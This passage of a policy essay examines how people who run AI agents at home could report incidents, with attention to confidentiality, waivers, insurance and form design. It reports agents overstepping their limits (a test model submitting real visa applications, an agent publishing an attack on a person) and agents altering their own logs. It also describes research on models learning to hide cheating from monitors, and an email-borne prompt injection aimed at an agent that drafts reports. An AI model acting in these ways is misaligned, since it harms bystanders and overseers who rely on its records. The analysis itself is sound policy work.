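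Hoefer also describes channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. These channels are part of guidance for organizations, so a report about Ines's calendar would probably be unusual. The government has not settled what it expects of people like her. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

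### The White House threatens, then offers relief

In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's new framework for advanced AI lacked a way for companies to publicly report incidents that models caused before release, a gap that the Hugging Face break-in had exposed.

The administration became stricter after Anthropic disclosed another mistake. A model that Anthropic was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and reported no damage to its systems. Like Ines's agent, the model used a page open to it to do something nobody had wanted.

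The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded in October that AI companies must disclose such incidents and repair the harm. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that it did not specify any penalties. The statement was also not a statute, and on November 30 Fischer and Presta still found that no federal law clearly required companies to report when their agents escaped. Ines had no obligations under the statement because it concerned companies.

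In November the task force reportedly tried to persuade AI companies to disclose critical incidents voluntarily. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post by Emergent, which sells app-building software, describes a closed meeting at which officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. Officials reportedly thought that existing standards for taking regulatory action discouraged companies from sharing information.

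This account may be unreliable, because it relies on an unnamed official and dates the meeting both to November 14, which was a Saturday, and to a Thursday. The task force does not appear to have published the advice. If the account is accurate, the advice resembles a temporary penalty waiver that each agency could choose whether to adopt. Customers, victims and state attorneys general could still sue. A company that reported shortly before the waiver expired would also have no assurance that its regulator would remain lenient afterward. Pilots have much more assurance, because the FAA publishes the terms of its waiver and has kept one in place for decades.

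Extending the November offer to private individuals would do little for Ines, because federal regulators are unlikely to pursue her over one missed appointment even without a promise not to. She is more worried about the stranger's lawyer and her email account.

### SAFE has suitable reports but the wrong reporters

The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) covers incidents much more like hers. Members would have to report when an AI system accesses someone else's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorized. According to Axios, they would also report certain near misses. An incident would not have to injure anyone to be reportable. Andrew's gym booking would almost certainly count. Ines's case would depend on whether using a valid cancellation link in a misdirected email was unauthorized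 access.

The draft also states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company that believed its agent was in a simulation would still have to report, though it could give that belief as an explanation. This is simpler than the FAA's approach, in which a pilot's protection depends on showing that a violation was inadvertent. SAFE does not need such a test because it has no penalties to waive. Axios reports that SAFE's supporters are relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat information. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback. That is encouraging for companies, but people who run agents at home do not have the industry's habit of sharing such information.

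SAFE's deadlines suit organizations with lawyers and security staff. Members would

- notify affected organizations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of data
- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days
- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate
- provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

Cybersecurity Dive notes that security, legal and investigative constraints could limit what an organization publishes after 30 days. The public report would be a particular problem for a private operator. A company can publish under its own name and present itself as responsible. Ines could leave her name out, but the clinic would recognize the event, especially if she had notified it as soon as possible. The draft's duty to inform affected parties might help the stranger get a new appointment sooner, but it also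 makes the incident harder to keep secret.

The Linux Foundation's announcement promises confidential collection but does not explain how SAFE would remove identifying details or when it would delete names. These omissions matter more because the organization cites NASA's aviation scheme as a model, and NASA returns the strip bearing the reporter's name to the reporter. SAFE also wants members to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software around a model to a flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. When someone runs an agent at home, these records are on their own computer and full of private messages that would be difficult to anonymize.

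The bigger obstacle is membership. The draft invites developers, deployers, cloud and tool companies, critical infrastructure operators and independent researchers to take part, and government agencies to observe without any control. Private individuals who run agents do not obviously fit any of these groups. The Open Secure AI Alliance is the coalition behind SAFE. Its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites "industry, researchers, and government partners" to join and still lists SAFE as a request for comments.

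The alliance grew from about two dozen organizations to more than 120 in its first week, but SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined. Unless they join, SAFE would have no agreement with the companies that hold many of the records behind incidents at home. For example, Andrew's agent ran on Anthropic's model, and SAFE could not require Anthropic to preserve or share any records it had.

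### A public database needs a public account

Ines could submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone and lets them leave out their names. Its definition of an incident includes harm and near harm to people, property or the environment, so the size of the harm would probably not exclude her report. Editors review submissions before adding them.

But the submission form asks for a link to a published account, such as a news article. Ines would first have to write a public post about the cancellation or persuade a journalist to cover it. The database could keep her name off the submission, but her post would still be public.

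The form works well for people who want to collect and classify what is already public, but it gives an analyst no way to ask Ines privately for her log. People have little reason to attach sensitive material to a record that everyone can read, which helps explain the gaps that Ezell and colleagues found in such databases.

### Proposals to hear from more people

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed a hybrid system in 2024. Organizations would have to report some incidents and could choose to report others, and members of the public could also file reports. The California frontier policy report similarly argued in 2025 that combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users would produce the most evidence. Users see what models do in places the developers never tested, which adds to what developers know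 about how their models work.

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents and lets the public report them voluntarily, but it uses the same definition of an incident for both groups, which defeats much of the purpose of a voluntary channel. Europe's aviation regulation handles this better because its voluntary channel accepts more than its mandatory one. California could keep its high threshold for developers and accept much smaller incidents from the public. The Office of Emergency Services might then receive thousands of minor complaints, such as reports of rude chatbots. It would need analysts to sort them, though a form limited to actions by agents might keep the number manageable.

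A hybrid system also doesn't automatically protect anyone. It determines who can send a report, but Ines would still need to know what the recipient may do with it.

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, including that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. It would also extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and require independent investigations of serious enough events. Developers would have to preserve specified data, fix the failures and share the lessons. These recommendations respond to the Hugging Face case, where the investigations were voluntary and limited in scope. The proposals apply to developers, and a duty to report near misses would be almost impossible to enforce against people who run agents at home.

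GovAI also recommends more reliable ways for investigators to tell whose agent did what, which could indirectly affect an operator's decision to report. Suppose Ines's agent had to identify itself when it opened the clinic's cancellation page. Even if the identifier named only the model provider, the clinic could ask the provider, whose records might lead to her. This raises the chance that someone identifies her without a report, so under the earlier cost-benefit test, a much smaller waiver could make reporting worthwhile.

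Attribution would also have drawbacks. Websites could more easily block agents or track what people do with them. Operators could avoid attribution by modifying open-source software or running their own models, so it would work best on people who weren't trying to hide.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), written for Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab in response to the RAISE Act, is the proposal that comes closest to including agents people run at home. Matias and Zhang argue that training compute is a poor guide to an agent's danger, and that better criteria would include how autonomous the agent is, where people use it and which tools it has. By these criteria, a small model with access to someone's mailbox and browser could be more dangerous than a much larger model that only answers questions.

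Their evidence includes a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that adapted its strategy as it spread. They also point to the number of people who now use agents. Meta's agent system Muse, released in September, quickly reached more than four million users. Meta may be able to monitor many of those agents, but a developer that releases open weights usually can't see what happens on other people's computers.

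Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover all the organizations and people involved in deploying a model. They do not specify in their summary whether private operators would have a duty to report, and a voluntary channel seems more realistic. They also note that there are no agreed standards for reporting AI incidents, so reports from different parties might be hard to combine. A clinic might record that a patient canceled, a model provider might record a completed task, and Ines might record an error by her agent, without anyone realizing that all three records described the same event.

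Matias and Zhang expect the RAISE Act to give some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. Easier reporting would help home operators too, but without protection Ines would still risk exposure even if the form took no effort, and that risk was by far the larger burden in the earlier test.

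## What should protection cover, and what should it exclude?

The main objection to protecting people like Ines is that it could make them careless and leave their victims with nothing. Ines let software clear her calendar without checking with her, and a stranger lost five weeks of treatment. If she can avoid any consequences by filing a report, she has less reason to be careful next time. Economists call this *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences. It could be worse among operators than among pilots, who can be hurt by their own mistakes.

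How much a scheme would reduce care depends on how much care the threat of a penalty produces now. In the earlier example, a full waiver was worth only $20 to an operator with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being identified. Such an unlikely penalty can't be deterring her much, so waiving it does little damage. When an agent acts in public and somebody may well trace its operator, a waiver is worth more to the operator and, for the same reason, is more likely to make her careless.

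The usual reply to concerns about victims is that a scheme can protect the report without restricting other evidence or the right to compensation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (July 2026), for example, recommends that governments both clarify who is liable for agents' mistakes and set up a voluntary, anonymized reporting database like NASA's.

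### When the operator is the only witness

Suppose a law bars anyone from using Ines's report against her in court. The stranger can still sue for compensation, relying on the clinic's records and the log on Ines's laptop. But that right is worth almost nothing, because the clinic's records show an ordinary cancellation and the stranger doesn't know the log exists.

It was also worth almost nothing before she reported. If Ines would otherwise have kept quiet, the restriction takes nothing from the stranger. But the stranger is worse off if Ines would have phoned the clinic to own up and now feels that filing a report is enough. Andrew told the booking company about its security hole, but apparently nobody told the person who lost their place at the gym. The recipient of a report could tell the victim what happened without naming the operator, though in Ines's case the clinic might then look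 up the booking and find her email address.

A narrow restriction bars only the report itself. If the stranger's lawyer saw the report, the lawyer couldn't quote it but could learn from it that there was a log, and demand the log. A broad restriction also bars evidence that people found because of the report, as the FAA's promise does in its own enforcement cases. The FAA has radar, so it can often build a case without the pilot's report. In Ines's case, all the evidence would trace back to her report, so a broad restriction would in practice give her immunity. The narrow restriction is fairer to the stranger, but it helps Ines only as long as her report stays secret.

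Both rules need an exception for records that existed before the report, or Ines could protect her log by attaching it to her report. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 already makes such an exception for American hospitals. It protects the safety reports they send to approved organizations, but not the patient's original medical record.

The log also has to survive and be accurate. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* (Li) describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory and another that escalated a dispute with an insurance company. In both cases, it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. An agent may also falsify its records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which found that agents had altered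 the recorded results of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed.

Hua and colleagues built a system, which works with OpenClaw, to make later tampering detectable. After each action, the software computes a short code that would change if anyone edited the record, signs the code and sends it to the user. It also stores some of these codes on a public blockchain. The system assumes that nobody has modified the recording software, but Ines could do so because she controls all the software on her laptop. A reporting scheme could still require her to keep a copy of the log and submit its code with her report. The code would show whether anyone had changed the log since Wednesday, though not whether the log was accurate then.

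### Four scopes and who can grant them

| Scope | Who could grant it | Whom it would not bind |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality only | Whoever receives the reports; a legislature can give the promise legal force | Courts that order disclosure, unless a statute prevents it; anyone who recognizes the event |
| Use restriction | An agency or prosecutor for their own cases; a legislature for every court under its laws | Companies deciding whether to close an account; foreign courts; anyone with other evidence |
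| Waiver of public penalties | The agency or prosecutor who would otherwise seek the penalty; a legislature more widely | Victims, companies, and authorities that did not join |
| Civil immunity | A legislature; a company, but only for its own claims | Prosecutors and regulators; companies closing accounts; foreign courts |

A charity could offer confidentiality immediately, but as the Boston College interviews showed, a subpoena may override a private promise. Restricting the use of a report in the stranger's lawsuit would require legislation, because neither a prosecutor nor the charity can decide what evidence a civil court admits. Public penalties are easier to waive, since each authority can waive its own, but regulators and prosecutors are the least likely to pursue Ines.

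Model providers and platforms can't waive a fine, but they can promise not to close a customer's account over an event the customer reported, and they can give up claims for their own losses. For Ines, such a promise might be worth more than one from a prosecutor, but it would have to come from the right company. A promise from Anthropic would not stop her email provider from closing her account.

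*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that reporting systems may work better when reporters share an interest in monitoring the risks, or when the systems offer safe harbors or other incentives. Operators gain little from one another's reports, so a scheme for them would depend more on incentives. Civil immunity would be a strong incentive, but the stranger would bear the loss. For ordinary mistakes, the better choice is confidentiality backed by law, a narrow use restriction, and waivers from whichever authorities and companies will join. Ines would still face some risk of a lawsuit, and that risk will keep some operators from reporting.

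### Which conduct should lose the waiver?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbors in which organizations that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them can receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. A scheme for individuals could also require them to correct the problem, and could reduce the penalty instead of cancelling it. The scheme would need at least five exclusions.

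An operator who tells an agent to wreck a rival's bookings should get no waiver, even if the agent hits the wrong business. Insurers already have wording for this. PropertyCasualty360's *Personal Umbrella Liability Policy DL 98 01 05 26 Contract Analysis* (2026) examines a standard American policy that adds liability cover on top of home and car insurance. The policy excludes injury or damage that the policyholder "expected or intended," even if the harm is of a different kind or falls on a different person than expected. For agents, the exclusion should depend on whether the operator intended the harm, not just the action, because Ines did intend a cancellation.

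Recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, is harder to define for agents. OpenClaw's default settings let a trusted operator's agent run commands without approval. If accepting the default were reckless, the scheme would exclude a large share of operators and protect hardly anyone. A fairer test is whether the operator knew about a specific danger, perhaps from an earlier incident or a victim's complaint, and carried on anyway.

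The pilots' waiver excludes people with a recent finding against them, but no authority makes such findings about people who run agents at home. Using their past reports in place of findings would punish them for reporting. A better rule would exclude an operator who lets the same failure happen again after a fair chance to fix it. If Ines blocks her agent from cancelling anything and it then sends an embarrassing email, she should keep her protection because this is a different failure. She should also keep it if the agent cancels forty strangers' appointments overnight, before she has read the log and had a chance to fix the problem.

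Protection should not cover further harm that an operator lets the agent do after learning of the original harm. The operator should have to pause the agent but not delete it, because deletion could destroy the evidence.

The reporting deadline should start when the operator learns of the incident. Ten days works for pilots, but an agent can rewrite its own files in minutes, so a shorter limit might preserve more evidence. An operator who misses the deadline could lose the waiver but keep confidentiality, because a late report can still be informative.

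### Six days with the agent still running

MJ Rathbun's operator is a difficult test of what protection should cover, assuming that the operator's story is true and that they understood the harm on the first day, though neither is certain.

| Exclusion | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Intended harm | No, since the operator neither ordered nor saw the attack |
| Recklessness | Arguable: the agent published without review, but no earlier attack had warned the operator |
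| Repeated events | No, the agent published no further attacks |
| Failure to stop the agent | Yes, on the face of it |
| Late report | No, if the limit is ten days |

If a pilot-style reporting deadline were the only deadline, this operator would have met it despite leaving the agent running the whole time. The duty to stop an agent therefore needs its own, much shorter deadline.

It is less clear what the operator should have done within that deadline. Shutting down the agent would not have removed the post about Shambaugh, which stayed online even after the agent apologized. Deleting the post and leaving the agent running would have helped him more. That argues for a duty to limit the harm, whether or not that means stopping the agent. But an agent that had just attacked one person might have attacked another, and the operator's luck that it didn't is a poor reason to excuse them.

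The operator responded to the criticism by telling the agent to act more professionally. This was a mistake if the operator believed it would work, but a gamble with another person's reputation if the operator doubted it and wanted to see what happened next. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh guesses that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. A fixed limit of 24 hours would avoid having to determine what an operator was thinking, but it would exclude one who was in the hospital without a laptop and protect one who watched with amusement for 23 hours.

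The scheme could split the event, waiving penalties for the original post but not for the six days that followed. This would be fair but hard to apply, because a post does more damage as more people read it, and nobody could say exactly how much of the damage to attribute to each period. Excluding the operator from every protection would be simpler, but it might have meant that nobody outside ever saw the personality file, the best clue to why the agent did it. It would be better to remove the waiver for the six days and keep the operator's identity confidential.

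### Does punishment teach concealment?

Each exclusion brings back a penalty, which gives people a reason to hide incidents. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) studies a similar problem in AI training. If developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating on a task, the model may learn to hide the cheating instead of stopping.

Hochberg analyzes this with a mathematical model in which solving a task earns a reward of 1. Cheating costs k, and hiding it costs a further c. The monitor catches open cheating with probability o and hidden cheating with a lower probability, h, and the system gets no reward when it is caught. Hiding then pays better than cheating openly if

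o − h > c

On a task that the system can't solve honestly, giving up earns nothing. If hiding pays better than cheating openly, the penalty will end the cheating only if

h > 1 − c − k

Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of hidden cheating, and that k and c are both 0.05. Open cheating earns 0.05 on average and hidden cheating earns 0.60, so the system learns to hide its cheating. Hidden cheating would earn less than open cheating only if the monitor caught more than 85 percent of hidden cheating. Even then the system would cheat openly, because that still earns 0.05 and giving up earns nothing.

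In the model, developers can get better results by removing the reward for all cheating, for example by repairing the flaw that makes it possible, or by rewarding the system for honestly reporting that it can't do a task. In simulations of a neural network, the reward for reporting often failed if developers introduced it with the penalty, but it nearly always worked if they introduced it at the start of training.

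Hochberg also reanalyzed 266 published training runs in which a deception detector scored language models on coding tasks. The final model had a low deception score in 119 runs, but in 75 of those, its solutions passed a visible test more than ten percentage points more often than they passed all the tests. A low score was therefore weak evidence of good behavior. Gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty but in only 13 of 90 with the largest penalty, so the runs do not show that penalties made the models' behavior worse.

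This research is about AI systems and the developers who train them, and it did not test human reporters. Its one figure about people, from a 2000 review, is an estimate that 50 to 96 percent of adverse events in medicine went unreported. Ines's choice is similar to a model's in that she too can weigh the drawbacks of hiding against the penalty she might avoid. But training adjusts a model over many rounds of reward, whereas Ines decides once, guided by her conscience and a vague idea of the law. Despite their flaws, the Danish and Dutch aviation cases are better evidence of how people respond to punishment. Hochberg's results may matter more for preventing incidents, since an agent that had learned to report that the gym class was full might not have cancelled somebody else's place.

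### Liability, immunity or compensation

A reporting scheme has to fit into a wider system for dealing with the harm itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which proposed the reporting hub, published a report on the options, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025).

Liability encourages care because victims can sue for damages. Haykel expects courts to struggle with causation, foreseeability, and dividing the blame. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a plaintiff who is even 1 percent at fault can recover nothing. Twelve states reduce damages in proportion to the plaintiff's share of the fault, and 33 do the same but bar recovery once that share reaches about half. The stranger in Ines's case mistyped an email address, which could be enough to defeat the whole claim in Virginia. Preserving victims' claims therefore helps them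 less in some states than in others.

Haykel's report focuses mainly on suing developers, and the users in it are often victims. One was a Washington Post reporter whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without permission. The report suggests presuming that a developer is liable if its agent departed from accepted reliability practices, partly because developers can often prevent harm at the lowest cost. That reasoning is less convincing when the problem is how someone set up an agent at home. Ines could have required approval for cancellations, and the company that made the model did not control that setting.

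Lawmakers can offer immunity as an incentive for safety measures. A California bill, SB 813, would have given developers a defense in injury and property-damage lawsuits if they passed audits by state-approved private bodies. Haykel worries that these bodies would compete for customers by being lenient, and that the science of AI reliability is too immature to justify a shield. Ines has no safety program to audit and can offer only information about something that has already gone wrong. One of Haykel's narrower versions of the shield would block claims by people who chose to use the product but let bystanders sue. By that logic, the stranger, who never agreed to deal with Ines's agent, should keep the right to sue her.

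A no-fault compensation fund would pay people harmed by AI agents without requiring them to prove fault. The American vaccine injury program has paid more than $4 billion this way since the 1980s, and twelve states have no-fault car insurance. Contributions to an agent fund would be hard to set because nobody has good data on how often agents cause harm or how much. If joining were voluntary, the safest developers might stay out, and those who joined might take less care because the fund would pay for the harm. Haykel proposes collecting the data through incident reports, so no-fault reporting could make no-fault compensation more practical.

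### Who could pay the victim?

Winning a lawsuit does little for a victim if the operator has no money. People who cannot pay damages also have little reason to buy liability insurance, so *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the law has to require it. But in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect such a requirement to be hard to enforce against people who misuse AI, especially those running open-weight models.

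Some operators already have insurance that might pay. Ordinary home liability policies typically exclude libel and slander, according to Fortune's *Personal Liability Insurance Explained*, but the umbrella policy PropertyCasualty360 examined covers both. It excludes statements the policyholder knew were false, which would not obviously rule out a claim against someone who never read the agent's post. It also pays for a lawyer, and its exclusions do not mention AI. Insurance would probably not cover Ines, because a missed appointment is not property damage and would be a bodily injury only if the delay made the stranger's condition worse.

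The new insurance products are for businesses. In November 2026, the American insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized companies that covers claims by outsiders when an agent exceeds its authorized scope or acts without required approval (Bacudo, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). Many home incidents fit that description too. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that other insurers are increasingly interested in standard clauses that remove generative AI from commercial liability policies, though it is too early to know how many will use them. If similar clauses spread to personal policies, operators could lose the cover they have now without noticing.

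Hua and colleagues built a system that automatically pays claims from a deposit when an agent breaks a promise recorded in advance. In tests, it detected a violation in 64 percent of the runs that contained one, or 80 percent when the agent software recorded permissions and actions in a more structured form. But only registered participants in a session can claim, so the stranger could not, because they were never a participant in Ines's session.

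A public fund could cover bystanders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds considerable academic support for no-fault compensation for AI harms, but much less for full state funding, which could leave taxpayers paying for the losses while companies keep the profits. A levy on model providers would avoid this, though it would not reach people who run free models on their own machines.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Haykel also describes, could be a model for protecting both the stranger and Ines. It pays victims when the responsible party can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from that party. A fund for harm caused by agents could do the same, but not seek repayment from operators who reported honestly and on time. If accepting the payment also settled the stranger's claim against her, Ines would get most of the benefit of civil immunity without the stranger bearing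 the cost.

Such a fund would bring back some moral hazard, so it might charge reporters a small fixed amount, like the excess on an insurance policy. It would also attract fraud, since two friends could invent an incident and split the payment. Keeping payments modest and requiring reporters to submit the log would help deter this. The fund could not work without reports, because nobody knows that the stranger has a claim until Ines comes forward.

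## Who should receive reports, and how?

Whether Ines comes forward may depend as much on who asks her as on what they promise. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studies incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail and health care, and identifies seven choices to make in setting up a reporting system. It does not single out people who run agents at home, so the last column of the table is an inference.

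| Choice | Options | For home operators |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning about safety, or holding somebody accountable | Learning |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, companies, employees, governments and others | Operators send reports to a neutral body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three |
| How far things went | Hazards, exposure to a hazard, near misses or harm | Near misses and harm |
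| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Everyone, only the recipient, or nobody | The reporter chooses between the last two |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing information, public disclosure, audits or regulatory action | Staff share lessons and warn whoever can fix the problem |

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people will not report their own mistakes to an office that may fine them. The stranger who lost the appointment therefore needs to be able to complain to a separate office whose staff can order a remedy.

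Near misses deserve a prominent place on the form. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. Reporting a near miss also carries little legal risk, since nobody has a loss to sue over, so an operator who is nervous about the scheme could start by reporting one.

Ines should not have to decide whether her incident was about safety, privacy or security. The staff do have to sort reports, because they can publish a lesson about misdirected emails immediately, but publishing an unfixed security hole like the one in Andrew's gym software would help attackers exploit it.

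### Five possible recipients

The ratings in this table are judgments, and a particular organization could do better or worse than its type.

| Recipient | Would operators trust it? | Can it keep names secret? | Does it understand agents? | Can it serve people abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Not much, since it can punish them | Only as far as its statute allows | Varies | Rarely |
| Neutral public body | Probably, if it has no power to punish | Yes, if lawmakers give it that power | It would have to hire experts | It can take their reports, but its secrecy law ends at the border |
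| University or nonprofit | Depends on its reputation | Not usually against a subpoena | Often | Yes, with the same legal limit |
| Model provider | Not much, since it can close their accounts | Not against a subpoena, and it may have its own duty to report | Yes, and it may hold the records | Yes, but only its own customers |
| Framework's community | Regulars might, newcomers less so | No, since most discussion is public | Yes, for its own software | Yes |

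A neutral public body is the best choice if lawmakers give its reports strong confidentiality protections. Besides NASA, another precedent is the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which collects near-miss reports from offshore oil and gas workers under a federal law that keeps the reports away from regulators and out of court. People who report incidents seem to value this protection. Wei and Heim cite a survey of health-care providers in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery.

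A neutral scheme can still fail, however. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railroads, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined it, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Ines would not need an employer to join on her behalf, but she could just as easily decide that reporting achieves nothing.

She might also never think of contacting a public body. The longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025), cites a European Commission poll in which 81 percent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a government agency. The organizations closest to Ines are OpenClaw's developers and her model provider. Neither is a good recipient, but either could direct her to one. A "report an incident" command in OpenClaw could open the neutral body's form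 without sending anything to the developers.

A nonprofit could start sooner than a public body, but its legal position would be weak, so it would have to collect as little identifying information as possible. As with NASA, no court could obtain names that the nonprofit didn't hold. Collecting less also offers the best protection for operators abroad, because it does not depend on a foreign judge respecting an American or European secrecy law.

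### Contact without a name

Suppose Ines first reports that her agent cancelled a stranger's appointment while clearing clashes. An analyst would want to know whether the agent had checked the name on the confirmation, and whether its memory files included an instruction to resolve clashes without asking. The framework's developers could add a check if the agent never checked the name, but that would not have helped if it checked the name and cancelled anyway. Ines could answer both questions in five minutes, but she wouldn't know to include the answers in her first report.

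Staff running a confidential scheme can phone the person who filed a report to ask questions, but her name is at risk of exposure until the questions are over. If the scheme is anonymous, they can't call her, and Wei and Heim note that the reports may be less reliable. They also cite evidence that people still fear being identified even when a scheme is anonymous.

A one-time code would let an analyst ask questions without learning Ines's name:

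1. When Ines submits the form, the website shows her a long random code once.
2. The scheme stores the report with a scrambled version of the code, which it can check but can't turn back into the original.
3. An analyst attaches questions to the report.
4. Ines returns to the website a few days later, enters the code, and reads and answers them.

GlobaLeaks, free software that organizations use to collect anonymous tips, works in much the same way and gives each person a 16-digit receipt.

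The code would also let an anonymous reporter prove that they came forward. If a data protection authority that had joined the scheme traced the cancellation to Ines, she could show it the code, and the scheme could confirm that a report with that code had arrived on Wednesday. She would give up her anonymity only when she needed the waiver.

With a code, Ines has to remember to come back, and if she loses it, the scheme can't send her another. The website must avoid recording her internet address, which could identify her almost as well as a name. She should write the code on paper, because an agent that can read her files could read a code saved in them. Some operators would prefer a phone call, so the form could offer one and promise to delete the number afterwards, as NASA does with names. The code should be the default, since people can give their names later but can't take them back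 once given.

### The first ten minutes

For their September 2026 paper, Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what a report about an agent should record. Their list has 17 items, including

- the messages between the user and the agent, and the agent's written reasoning
- the data it read and changed, and where outside data came from
- the tools it could use, and the ones it did use
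- how much autonomy its settings allowed, and how much it exercised
- who or what gave it the task, and whose permissions it used.

The paper is about attacks on agents, but it says the description of the agent could suit other incidents too. It leaves open which items should be mandatory. Very few should be for an individual filling in the form at home. The table shows a possible design.

| Minutes | What the form asks for | What Ines does |
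|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Stop any continuing harm, and copy the log somewhere the agent can't reach | Pauses the agent and copies its files to a USB stick |
| 2 to 6 | In up to 200 words: what you asked for, what the agent did, whom it affected and how you found out | Describes the clash, the cancellation link and reading the log on Wednesday |
| 6 to 9 | Tick boxes for the model, framework and tools, and whether the agent needed approval | Ticks email, calendar and browser, and "no approval needed" |
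| 9 to 10 | Save the code, and add logs later if you are willing | Writes the code on paper and closes the laptop |

The report has some value at this point, even if Ines never returns. Asking for the log at the start would probably deter many people, because preparing it takes longer than filling in the rest of the form.

The log needs cleaning because it contains passwords, private messages and the stranger's medical appointment. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence to keep from the evidence to disclose in a report. Their list includes authentication tokens, the digital keys that let an agent into an account. Investigators might want to know which token the agent used, but Ines should never send the token itself, because anyone who had it might be able to open her mailbox. The form could include a small program that searches the log on her own computer and replaces anything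 that looks like a password or token.

Other people's details are harder to remove without losing the lesson. If the program replaces every email address with "[address]," the analyst can't see that the confirmation was meant for somebody else. Consistent labels such as "Person A" and "Person B" would show that there were two people, but would still hide that their addresses differed by only one letter, which is how the mistake began. Ines could add that fact in a note. She should check the cleaned copy herself, since no program will recognize every private detail, and keep the original in case accuracy matters later. Any code she submits to prove that the log is unaltered must come from the original, because the cleaned copy would produce a different code.

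Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardized reports avoid narrative text and use broad categories, so that each contains a sufficient number of reports. This protects privacy, but a label like "calendar agent, unwanted cancellation" would not tell OpenClaw's developers what to fix. NASA's experience suggests that the narrative is the most useful part of a report. Whoever runs the scheme could keep Ines's account private, publish broad categories, and write a separate description of the hazard that leaves out the clinic and the date.

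Even published totals can reveal whether someone has filed a report. Suppose the scheme hides any category with fewer than five reports. A company that wants to know whether anyone has complained about its new calendar tool could file four false reports and wait. If the category appears, someone else has filed a report. Pustozerova and colleagues warn about this kind of trick, known as a Sybil attack. Publishing totals late and in broader groups would make it less useful.

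Most existing forms serve a different purpose. The security company Enkrypt AI runs the *Agent Incident Registry*, which has a short form asking for a link to a primary source, a sentence on what the agent did and an address for replies. But its staff need a source they can fetch, and they set aside anything they can't verify, so Ines would have the same difficulty as with the AI Incident Database.

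### Should the agent write the report?

An agent could draft the report in seconds. It can go through a log that Ines would find tedious to search and fill in version numbers she might get wrong. In the earlier cost-benefit test, where reporting took $25 worth of effort, a good draft might reduce that to a few dollars. That could make a full waiver attractive even to someone who expects never to be found.

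The agent's draft may be unreliable because the agent would be describing its own mistake. MJ Rathbun gave a fluent account of its history that nobody could verify, and agents in the Hugging Face break-in altered some of their own records. A draft can also mislead without any deception. If it begins "Due to an ambiguous calendar entry," Ines may accept that explanation because it sounds more expert than her own.

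Using AI to draft reports also creates privacy risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could manipulate an agent that files reports into disclosing information or hiding information in the text. An email in Ines's log could contain instructions for any AI that reads it to include her contact list in the report. If the drafting model runs on a company's servers, the company also receives the log, perhaps for the first time.

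Some precautions would reduce these risks:

- Ines writes her 200 words before she sees a draft.
- A separate program does the drafting, with permission to read a copy of the log but not to change files or use the internet.
- Each factual statement in the draft has a link to the line of the log that supports it.
- Only Ines can send the report.

The last condition matters most for trust. If people heard that OpenClaw sometimes reported its owners, they might switch off logging or uninstall it. Even an offer to draft a report after every odd event could make them feel watched, so the command should do nothing until the operator runs it.

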